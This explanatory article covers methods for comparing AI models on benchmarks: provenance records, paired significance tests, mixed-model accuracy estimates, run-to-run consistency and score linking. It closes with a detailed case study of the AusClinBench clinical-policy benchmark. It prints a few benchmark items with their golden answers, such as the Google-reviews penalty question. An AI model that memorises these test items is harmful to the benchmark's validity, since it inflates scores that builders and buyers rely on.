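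Companies that offer the same model don't all run it the same way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may limit how much text the model can read, or store its weights less precisely to save memory. Faults in the provider's software can also weaken a model without showing up in the total score. The Network recommends comparing the results of a small trial run with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

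Some of the difference between the two models' scores will be due to chance. Models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. Even at temperature zero, replies can vary, for instance because of how the provider batches requests.

The safest way to compare a new model with an earlier one is to run both in the same week, using the same code and the same means of access. If the earlier model's score differs from its previous score by more than chance would explain, something other than the new model has changed.

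### What to record

A provenance record should let someone else repeat the run. The Network wants evaluators to keep full logs of the model and any model grader, and to record the model version, provider, code version and settings. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a shared format for such records, so that people can combine results from different laboratories. About 150 researchers and practitioners gave feedback on it. The example below draws on both sources but uses invented values.

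| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | Release 1.0, with the hash of its manifest |
| Evaluator and purpose | The builder; final run, 2 of 5 |
| Model | Dated identifier requested, and identifier the service returned |
| Service route | Developer's own service; any known limits on text length or precision |
| Time | Date and time of each reply |
| Settings | Temperature 1; high reasoning effort; longest reply allowed |
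| Tools | Calculator on, web search off; version of the running code |
| Safeguards | Developer's defaults |
| Input | Everything sent to the model, including standing instructions |
| Raw output | Full reply, length, errors and retries |
| Grading | Checker version, model grader and its full verdict |

Recording each run's purpose helps prevent someone from later mistaking a debugging run for a final result. Even with a complete record, a second run won't produce the same words, but its score should be within the range expected from chance.

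Once a developer withdraws a commercial model, people can still rescore its stored answers and compare them item by item with a newer model's, but they can't test it on new items, try a corrected prompt or measure how much its answers vary. When a developer announces a withdrawal date, the benchmark's builder should run the model several more times on the current release and on a draft of the next one. Builders can keep an open-weight model and the software that runs it, so it's worth including at least one in every comparison as a permanent reference.

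### The same prompt or the best prompt?

The Network's guide separates grading from generation. The same graders should score every model's answers, using the same criteria and rubrics. How strictly to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose. A firm that wants to swap one model for another and change nothing else should keep both the same. An evaluator who wants to find out what each model can do should look for a prompt that suits each one, because a model may do badly with a prompt written for its predecessor.

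Giving both models the same limit can also be unfair. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* (2026), tests with a fixed computing budget systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. A limit that never stopped an older model may cut off a newer one that works for longer. But a firm that pays for every word may care most about the score within a budget. A benchmark can publish scores both within the budget and beyond it, as long as they are in separate columns.

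Tuning the prompt on the test items inflates the score, and the Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and using the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. For a 200-item suite, that would leave 40 to 60 items for the final result, with a margin of error of 13 to 15 points for a model that gets half of them right. The Network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items usually matters more. A suite with 50 public items and 150 hidden ones could use the public items for tuning and all the hidden ones for the final score. Each model should get the same number of tuning attempts, or the comparison will favour the one that got more.

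### Comparing models item by item

In this invented example, an old and a new model answer the same 200 items.

| | Old model right | Old model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model right | 140 | 24 | 164 |
| New model wrong | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The new model scores 82% and the old one 74%. If the two scores came from separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference would be:

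√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 200) = 4.1 points

The 95% interval would then run from about −0.1 to 16.1 points, so the models might be equally good. But this calculation ignores the fact that both models faced the same items. An unusually hard set would have lowered both scores and left the difference much the same. A paired calculation uses the items on which the models differ. If b is the number that only the new model got right, c the number that only the old one got right, and n the number of items, then:

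standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(24 + 8 − 16² / 200) / 200 = 2.8 points

The interval narrows to about 2.6 to 13.4 points without extra testing. The calculation needs only each model's result on each item, which is a good reason to publish those results as well as the totals.

*McNemar's test* uses the same 32 items and ignores the 168 on which the models had the same result. If the models were equally good, each of the 32 items would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8, in either direction, would be 0.7%. The test doesn't measure the size of the improvement, so it should accompany the interval rather than replace it. Someone should also read the eight items that only the old model got right, because a firm may depend on that kind of work.

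Both calculations assume that the items are independent. Suppose the 200 items come from 40 case studies with five items each, and the differences between the two models' scores on items from the same case study have a correlation of 0.2. Correcting for this multiplies the variance by 1.8 and widens the interval to 0.7 to 15.3 points. A simple way to account for related items without estimating the correlation is to average the differences within each case study and calculate the standard error from the 40 averages.

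Running each item several times reduces the margin of error, but only the part that comes from chance in the models' replies. The rest comes from the choice of items, and only more items can reduce it. If chance in the replies accounts for half of the variance in the item-by-item differences, five runs per item would reduce the margin from 5.4 points to 4.2, and even an unlimited number would reduce it only to 3.8. Counting five runs of 200 items as 1,000 separate items would give a margin of 2.4 points, which is much too small.

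Testing many differences produces false alarms. If a new model is no better or worse than ten earlier ones, and the ten tests are independent, the chance that at least one shows a difference at the 5% level is 40%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The result of 0.7% in the example would pass as one of five comparisons (a threshold of 1%) but not as one of ten (0.5%). Holm's method gives the same protection and is a little less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest result, then a slightly looser one to the next, and stops at the first that fails. A builder can avoid most of the problem by deciding before the run which comparison matters most.

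### These items or all such items?

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

Benchmark accuracy covers only the benchmark's own questions, so the only uncertainty is whether the model would answer them the same way again. Generalized accuracy covers similar questions in general, so estimates of it also depend on which questions the benchmark happens to include. NIST's *New Report* explains that the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can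 therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without enough evidence that they differ on similar questions in general. Buyers nearly always want to know about generalized accuracy, since they will ask the model different questions. No formula can correct for a biased selection of benchmark questions.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers an item correctly depends on the model's ability and the item's difficulty:

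log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1.5 would get an average item (difficulty 0) right 82% of the time, a harder one (difficulty 1) 62%, and an easier one (difficulty −1) 92%. The method estimates all abilities and difficulties together, treating the items as a sample from a larger population.

The team applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and a poor fit may point to a fault in the benchmark.

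The difficulty estimates are useful in themselves. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were harder for the models than its physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Life cycle experts may be no better at predicting which items will be hard for a model.

NIST published a companion guide, AI 800-2, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's July guide builds on it and still links to the January draft, and no final version appears to have followed. On 24 November, NIST opened a draft on a related subject for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Until AI 800-2 is final, a builder who cites it should name the draft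 and its date.

### Average accuracy and consistency

Two models can each average 80% over five runs of a 200-item suite yet behave very differently when asked the same question again.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Gets the same 160 items right every time | Has an 80% chance on every item, every time |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Items right in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
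| Items right at least once | 80% | Almost 100% |

A firm can learn which tasks not to give Model A. Any of Model B's answers could be wrong, but B can do almost every task, so its results might improve a great deal if a checker could pick out the good answers.

NIST found a milder case in real data. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions.

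*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, argues that repeated trials should be a basic requirement because a single run can't measure consistency. It says the draft treats them too much as a way to increase precision. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability measure combined consistency, robustness to small changes and the models' ability to predict their own failures. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and newer models may do better.

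Newer models are very accurate on easy questions but still not fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark dated 24 November, tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions in families of four, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated runs and the related questions in a family. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the stricter score, with 92.4%.

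These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. This selection also biases the test against those five models when they are compared with later ones. But it can't explain why a model answers the same question correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others.

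The British fact-checking charity Full Fact scores consistency separately from factual accuracy. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its team put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but a handful were clearly inconsistent. Some chatbots also presented outdated information as current, an error that can occur even when answers are consistent. Daily testing reflects what users experience, but it doesn't distinguish chance variation from the effects of updates to the model or to the web pages it finds. Running each question several times on the same day would help to separate them.

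A life cycle benchmark could run each item five times and publish the average accuracy, the share of items right in all five runs and the share right in none. If an assessor checks every calculation, the average may be enough. A company that wants a model to calculate 1,000 product footprints unattended needs to look at the share of items right in all five runs.

### Linking scores across releases

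If the old model took only release 1.0 and the new one only release 2.0, their total scores aren't comparable. But if the releases share some unchanged items, these *common items* can link the two sets of scores. Exam boards have long used this method to compare candidates who sat different papers.

Suppose the releases share 60 items, of which the old model got 60% right and the new one 75%. The odds of a correct answer are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 for the old model and 0.75/0.25 = 3 for the new one, so the new model's odds are twice as high. On the items that are new in release 2.0, the new model scores 60%, or odds of 1.5. If the ratio holds there too, the old model's odds would be 0.75, for a score of about 43%. This estimate is rough because it treats all the items in each group as equally hard. A mixed model can make this estimate item by item.

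The estimate is no more precise than the comparison on the common items. If 13 of the 60 common items were answered correctly by only the new model and four by only the old model, the gap is 15 points with a margin of error of 13 points, so the old model's predicted score is very uncertain. When possible, the builder should instead run a few old models on both releases, which tests the link directly.

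Linking fails if the common items have leaked. A newer model that trained on them will do too well on them, so the older model's predicted score will be too low and progress will look faster than it was. Linking also fails if a prompt, label, tool or grader changed between the releases. It fails too if both models get nearly all the common items right, because the comparison then contains almost no information. The common items also have to cover every stratum, since a link based only on emission factors reveals little about interpretation.

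A less visible problem is that the relative difficulty of items may change between models. For example, long sums are easy for a model with a calculator but were hard for an older model without one. The builder can check for this by ranking the items common to both releases by difficulty for several old and new models, then leaving out any whose rank changed a lot. If most of them changed that much, no single scale fits both releases, and the builder should report the scores separately. Experts' difficulty labels are a poor substitute for common items because they predict so little about which items are hard for models.

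### Do rankings last longer than scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that scores don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but model rankings do to a surprising degree. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. If he is right, a benchmark builder should worry less about linking scores and more about whether models keep the same order across datasets.

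Image recognition in the 2010s offers evidence that model rankings can hold across benchmarks. Models ranked in largely the same order on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench also changed scores much more than rankings.

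Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models. The image models had all trained on the same data, whereas language models train on huge amounts of web text that outsiders can't inspect. A worse model's training may therefore have prepared it better for the test. He suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This works for open-weight models, but training a commercial model requires the developer's permission, and the test would then measure a version that customers don't use.

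Hardt's other reason is that language models take many different tests, whose results have to be combined into one ranking. He compares this to an election, where no voting system is perfect, and points out that the more diverse the tasks are, the more the ranking depends on irrelevant changes. For example, if Model A beats Model B on one task and loses to it on another, their average ranks are equal. Adding a weak model whose only win is over A on the second task puts B ahead, although neither A nor B has changed. A weighted average of scores avoids this problem, but the ranking still depends on the stratum weights and the grader.

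Hardt's argument therefore supports comparing models within a stratum more than it supports ranking them by a total.

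## How do the parts work together in one real benchmark?

AusClinBench tests whether AI models know the rules that Australian doctors have to follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises and what a doctor may bill. It's small, and its builder reports its faults in unusual detail, so a reader can trace it from a single question to the final verdict. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) describes release 1.4.1 of 23 October, which has 142 questions and results for 28 models. Epstein, a general practitioner and researcher at Monash University in Melbourne, wrote all the questions and had no outside funding.

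### From rule to item

One public item concerns a medical practice that wants to quote genuine Google reviews from its patients on its website. The model must state whether Australian law permits this and give the maximum penalty for an individual. The golden label is "no" and 60,000 Australian dollars.

Each item's record contains the source's web address, the date Epstein read it, the exact sentence that supports the label, and the date the rule took effect. A program called the freshness check later reopens each source and checks whether the sentence is still there.

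Every model answers each question twice. In the *blind* condition it gets only the question, and in the *rule-supplied* condition it also gets the clause from which Epstein wrote the label. Epstein counts a *recall failure* if the model is wrong blind but right with the clause, and a *reasoning failure* if it is wrong both times. On the website item, 12 of the 28 models were right blind and all 28 were right with the clause.

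Models reply by filling in named fields. An answer is correct only if every field matches the label exactly, with no partial credit and no model grader. A separate field lets the model decline to answer. Declining earns no point, but Epstein reports it separately from a *confident error*, because a product can pass a declined question to a person. Mistral Small and Claude Haiku 5.5 show why this matters. They were right on 53.3% and 54.7% of the questions, but Mistral Small never declined and gave confident errors on 46.7%. Haiku declined 20.4% and gave confident errors on 24.8%. (Haiku ran under different conditions, which may explain some of its caution, and nobody checked whether its refusals were sensible.)

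If a call to a model fails or the reply is unreadable, the program records a missing result instead of a wrong answer. Epstein left out one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, because 67 of its 284 replies were empty.

Exact matching makes some items easy to guess, so Epstein also publishes a score adjusted for chance. If g is the probability that a random guess is right, each item contributes:

(result − g) / (1 − g)

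The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On a yes-or-no question, g is 0.5, so a correct answer contributes 1 and a wrong one −1, which makes random guessing average zero. The benchmark treats g as zero on the website item because the model must also supply the penalty. The adjustment lowers Llama 4 Maverick's score from 51.5% to 45.6% but leaves GPT-6 Astra Pro's at 92.7%.

Five vaccine questions have no firm answer because the guideline takes no position. Epstein scores these separately from the other 137 questions, which make up the main score, and pairs each with a settled question on the same topic. In 115 of 140 answers to the unsettled questions (82%), the models gave a directive that the guideline doesn't contain. They handled both questions correctly in only 23 of the 140 pairs.

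### What the scores support

Blind accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Twenty-five models ran with the same prompts and a temperature of zero through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The top five on OpenRouter were GPT-6 Astra Pro (92.7%), GPT-6 Astra (92.0%), Claude Fable 5.1 (83.9%), Claude Opus 5 (83.2%) and Claude Fable 5 (82.2%). Epstein found no support for ranking these five. Their 95% intervals overlap, and McNemar's test with Holm's correction found no significant difference between any two.

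The five may still differ in quality. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is clear, and correcting for all 378 pairs of models lowers the significance threshold for each test from 5% to about 0.02%. GPT-6 Astra Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 10.5 points, and without that correction the margin of error on the difference is about eight points if the two results are independent. A buyer who had planned to compare only those two models would have had some reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra Pro.

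The other three models, all from Anthropic, ran in October through a Claude Code subscription. That setup couldn't enforce the answer format, and nobody recorded whether it added its own instructions or tools, so Epstein lists these models separately. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 86.1%.

Accuracy varied more clearly by domain:

| Domain | What it covers | Items | Public | Blind accuracy, all models |
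|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised medicines | Who qualifies for a subsidy and on what conditions | 24 | 5 | 56.0% |
| Billing | Which services a doctor may charge for, and in what combination | 52 | 12 | 64.8% |
| Professional obligations | Advertising, prescribing and other legal duties | 13 | 4 | 77.7% |
| Triage | When a patient needs urgent care, and first aid | 20 | 4 | 79.3% |
| Immunisation and screening | Ages, intervals and funded groups | 33 | 5 | 87.6% |

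The first figure rests on 671 answers but only 24 questions, and models tend to miss the same ones. Epstein therefore used a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. Accuracy on subsidised medicines was 16 to 47 points below immunisation, 6 to 40 below triage and 3 to 40 below professional obligations. Billing was 11 to 34 points below immunisation and 2 to 27 below triage. The data don't support ranking any other pair of topics. Billing has the most influence on the total because it makes up 37% of the questions, and Epstein doesn't claim that this percentage reflects its share of a doctor's work.

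Most errors disappeared when the models could read the rule. The comparison covers 3,398 pairs of answers, excluding items unsuited to it and those a model had declined to answer blind. At least one answer was wrong in 791 pairs. Of these, 684 (86%, with an interval of 78% to 94%) were recall failures, where the model was wrong blind but right with the clause. Another 81 were reasoning failures, where it was wrong both times, and in the other 26 it was right blind but wrong with the clause. These last two groups make up 2.4% and 0.8% of all pairs, too few to interpret, because 2.8% of one model's results changed when Epstein ran it twice.

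The 86% is a best case for giving a model its sources, because a real product would also have to find the right clause and could find an old one instead. The clause also sometimes contains the answer outright, as with the 60,000-dollar penalty. On the 37 items where the clause contained a value from the label, 92% of failures were recall failures, compared with 81% on the rest.

Outdated rules are a common source of error. Epstein could classify 153 of the 571 wrong blind answers from July. Of those, about 66% gave a superseded Australian rule, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% matched no rule. On one hidden question about a recent change to vaccine advice for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, all 28 models gave a wrong blind answer, and 25 of them gave the previous advice.

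### Right answers in the wrong words

Release 1.1, with 25 models, seemed to show 168 reasoning failures. Epstein read the answers behind most of them and found that many were correct. One model had answered "the entire limb" where the label was "entire_limb", and another had typed a range with a different kind of dash.

Eleven items had free-text labels of this kind. Epstein converted two for release 1.1 and the other nine for release 1.2, giving the models a list of options instead. This changed the prompts, so every model had to answer the converted items again. Reasoning failures fell to 77. All of the drop came from the nine items, where failures fell from 107 to 16. Blind scores rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points.

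Part of the drop may have a different cause, because recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it. On one item, blind accuracy went from 0% to 96%. A program that ignored capitals, underscores, dashes and articles would have marked only 25 of the 107 failures correct, and most of the others were paraphrases that a person would have to judge. Epstein can't separate the two effects with the existing data. A clinician could mark the original free-text answers, without seeing the models' names, to find out how many were right.

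The new format didn't make every item easy. One clause applies "unless there are exceptional circumstances", and 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applied even though they were given the clause.

Versions 1.1 and 1.2 both required reruns, so 2.0 and 3.0 would have been clearer numbers, but the changelog does include a warning that scores from the two releases aren't comparable.

Even adding models once changed older scores. Epstein had excluded any question that no model answered correctly, on the grounds that it was probably unclear. When a newer model answered one correctly, the question was included again and counted against every model that had missed it. Together with the first two repairs, this moved the July scores by up to about 1.4 points. The rule has had no effect since release 1.2, because every question has now been answered correctly by at least one model.

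### A label from a superseded guideline

The second correction concerns acute rheumatic fever, an immune reaction that can follow a bacterial infection and damage the heart. Patients receive penicillin injections every four weeks to prevent another episode. The question in one public item is how long, at a minimum, an Aboriginal teenager needs these injections after a single episode without heart disease.

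Epstein took the label, ten years or until age 21, from a 2017 review article, *Prescribing for people with acute rheumatic fever*, but the national guideline had since changed. *The 2020 Australian guideline for prevention, diagnosis and management* (Ralph, Noonan and colleagues, 2020) gives both the old ten-year rule and the new five-year one for patients whose hearts are unaffected. The guideline's table, RHDAustralia's *Recommended duration of secondary prophylaxis*, specifies at least five years after the latest episode or until age 21, whichever is longer. A patient who falls ill at 15 would have injections until 25 under the old rule and until 21 under the new one, a difference of about 50 injections.

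Nineteen of the 28 models had given the current answer and lost the point, while eight had given the old answer and earned it. For release 1.4.1, Epstein corrected the label and rescored the stored blind answers. Eighteen of the nineteen now get the point, and the other doesn't because it had also declined. The rule-supplied answers couldn't be rescored because their prompts had contained the 2017 text, so they count as missing until someone runs the models again.

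Screening by a panel of models might not have caught this label. About 70% of the models disputed it, but the lexicographers' project required six of eight (75%) before it sent an item to experts. On one billing item, by contrast, eight of nine models agreed on an answer that contradicted the official source.

The freshness check also missed the error, probably because it tests only whether the quoted sentence is still on its page. Journals don't normally rewrite old articles when the advice changes, and the 2017 article still contained the ten-year rule years after the new guideline came out. The new rule was in other documents, including *Therapeutics for rheumatic fever and heart disease*, a later article in the same journal.

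The check is more useful for a page that its publisher edits in place, such as an online price schedule. When the rule changes there, the old sentence disappears and the check fails. In an article or a numbered edition, the old sentence remains, so passing the check is no evidence that the rule is current. The check would pass even if the top of the page had a notice that the advice was out of date.

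A better check would also watch the page where the publisher announces changes. RHDAustralia's *ARF and RHD Guideline* lists its 2026 updates, which include an edited footnote to the table of durations. An alert about that footnote would have been a false alarm for this item, since the five-year rule stayed the same, but it would have sent someone to the right table. The 2017 article mentioned that a new edition was expected in 2018, and an item's record could include such a date as a reminder to check again. It's also safer to take a label from the guideline itself than from an article that summarises it.

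A life cycle benchmark would have the same problem with annual emission factors. The UK's 2025 figure for electricity will stay in the 2025 file even after new editions come out.

### A verdict that depends on two labels

On 10 July 2026, before running any model, Epstein wrote a *stopping rule* for deciding whether the leading model knows Australian clinical policy well enough. Models fail if the whole 95% Wilson interval for the leading model's blind accuracy is below a threshold, and pass if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the threshold, the benchmark needs more items.

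Epstein raised the threshold from 90% to 95% on 7 September, after seeing the results of release 1.2, arguing that one error in ten is too many for a rule that decides a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. That clinical argument is reasonable, but Epstein could have made it just as well in July. The paper discloses the change, and also that a "fail" verdict would continue the project and that Epstein's consultancy could benefit from the attention.

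Applying the Wilson formula to 137 questions shows what the change did:

| Verdict | Correct answers needed at 90% | Correct answers needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail | 116 or fewer | 125 or fewer |
| Undecided | 117 to 130 | 126 to 135 |
| Models pass | 131 or more | 136 or 137 |

GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 right, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%, so the verdict is undecided at both the 90% and 95% thresholds. The verdict would become "fail" at 95% if two of the labels it matched turned out to be wrong, and at 90% if 11 did.

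The higher threshold also makes passing very hard, because a model must get at least 136 of the 137 questions right. A model that gets 97% of such rules right would have only about an 8% chance of passing, and one that gets 99% right would have a 60% chance. Epstein estimates that about 350 questions would be enough for a "fail" verdict if the leading model kept scoring 92.7%.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses in the rule. The leader is the best of 28 models, so its score probably includes some luck. The rule also sets no maximum number of questions, so a builder can keep adding questions and rechecking the verdict, which makes a false verdict more likely.

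It is quite possible that more labels are wrong, because Epstein wrote all of them and nobody has independently reviewed them yet, though two experienced general practitioners are due to do so. Besides the rheumatic fever label, Epstein has already had to correct one from July. Fixing further errors may be more likely to raise the leading model's score than to lower it, since a strong model usually loses a point when the label is wrong, as most models did on the rheumatic fever item. But reviewing only the ten questions it missed would bias the result in its favour. If two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every item, all 142 would take a combined 71 hours. That seems modest for a benchmark that Epstein hopes regulators could use as a template for setting minimum standards for AI in clinical products.

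### What AusClinBench has and lacks

Epstein doesn't cite the proposal by Donaldson and colleagues, and a test of short factual answers needs some of the proposal's parts less. The table compares the two.

| Part of the proposal | In AusClinBench? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Partly | Methods and scores are public. The code and 30 items are available on request, but the other 112 items and the raw answers are private |
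| Versioned | Has | Numbered releases, with a dated list of changes and warnings about which scores are comparable |
| Task-stratified | Has | Five domains with separate results, though two have 20 items or fewer |
| Public prompts across the workflow | Partly | At least four public items per domain, but only on rules, not diagnosis or treatment decisions in general |
| Golden labels | Has | Every label has a quoted source, but one person wrote them all |
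| Adjudication protocol | Lacks | No second expert has answered or reviewed the items |
| Citation checker | Lacks | Models don't cite sources. The freshness check covers only the benchmark's own |
| Unit checker | Lacks | A field such as the penalty in Australian dollars fixes the unit in advance |
| Method checker | Lacks | Exact matching tests the answer, not how the model reached it |
| Provenance record | Partly | Prompts, dates, routes and most providers are on file, but not reasoning settings or the precision of open-weight models |
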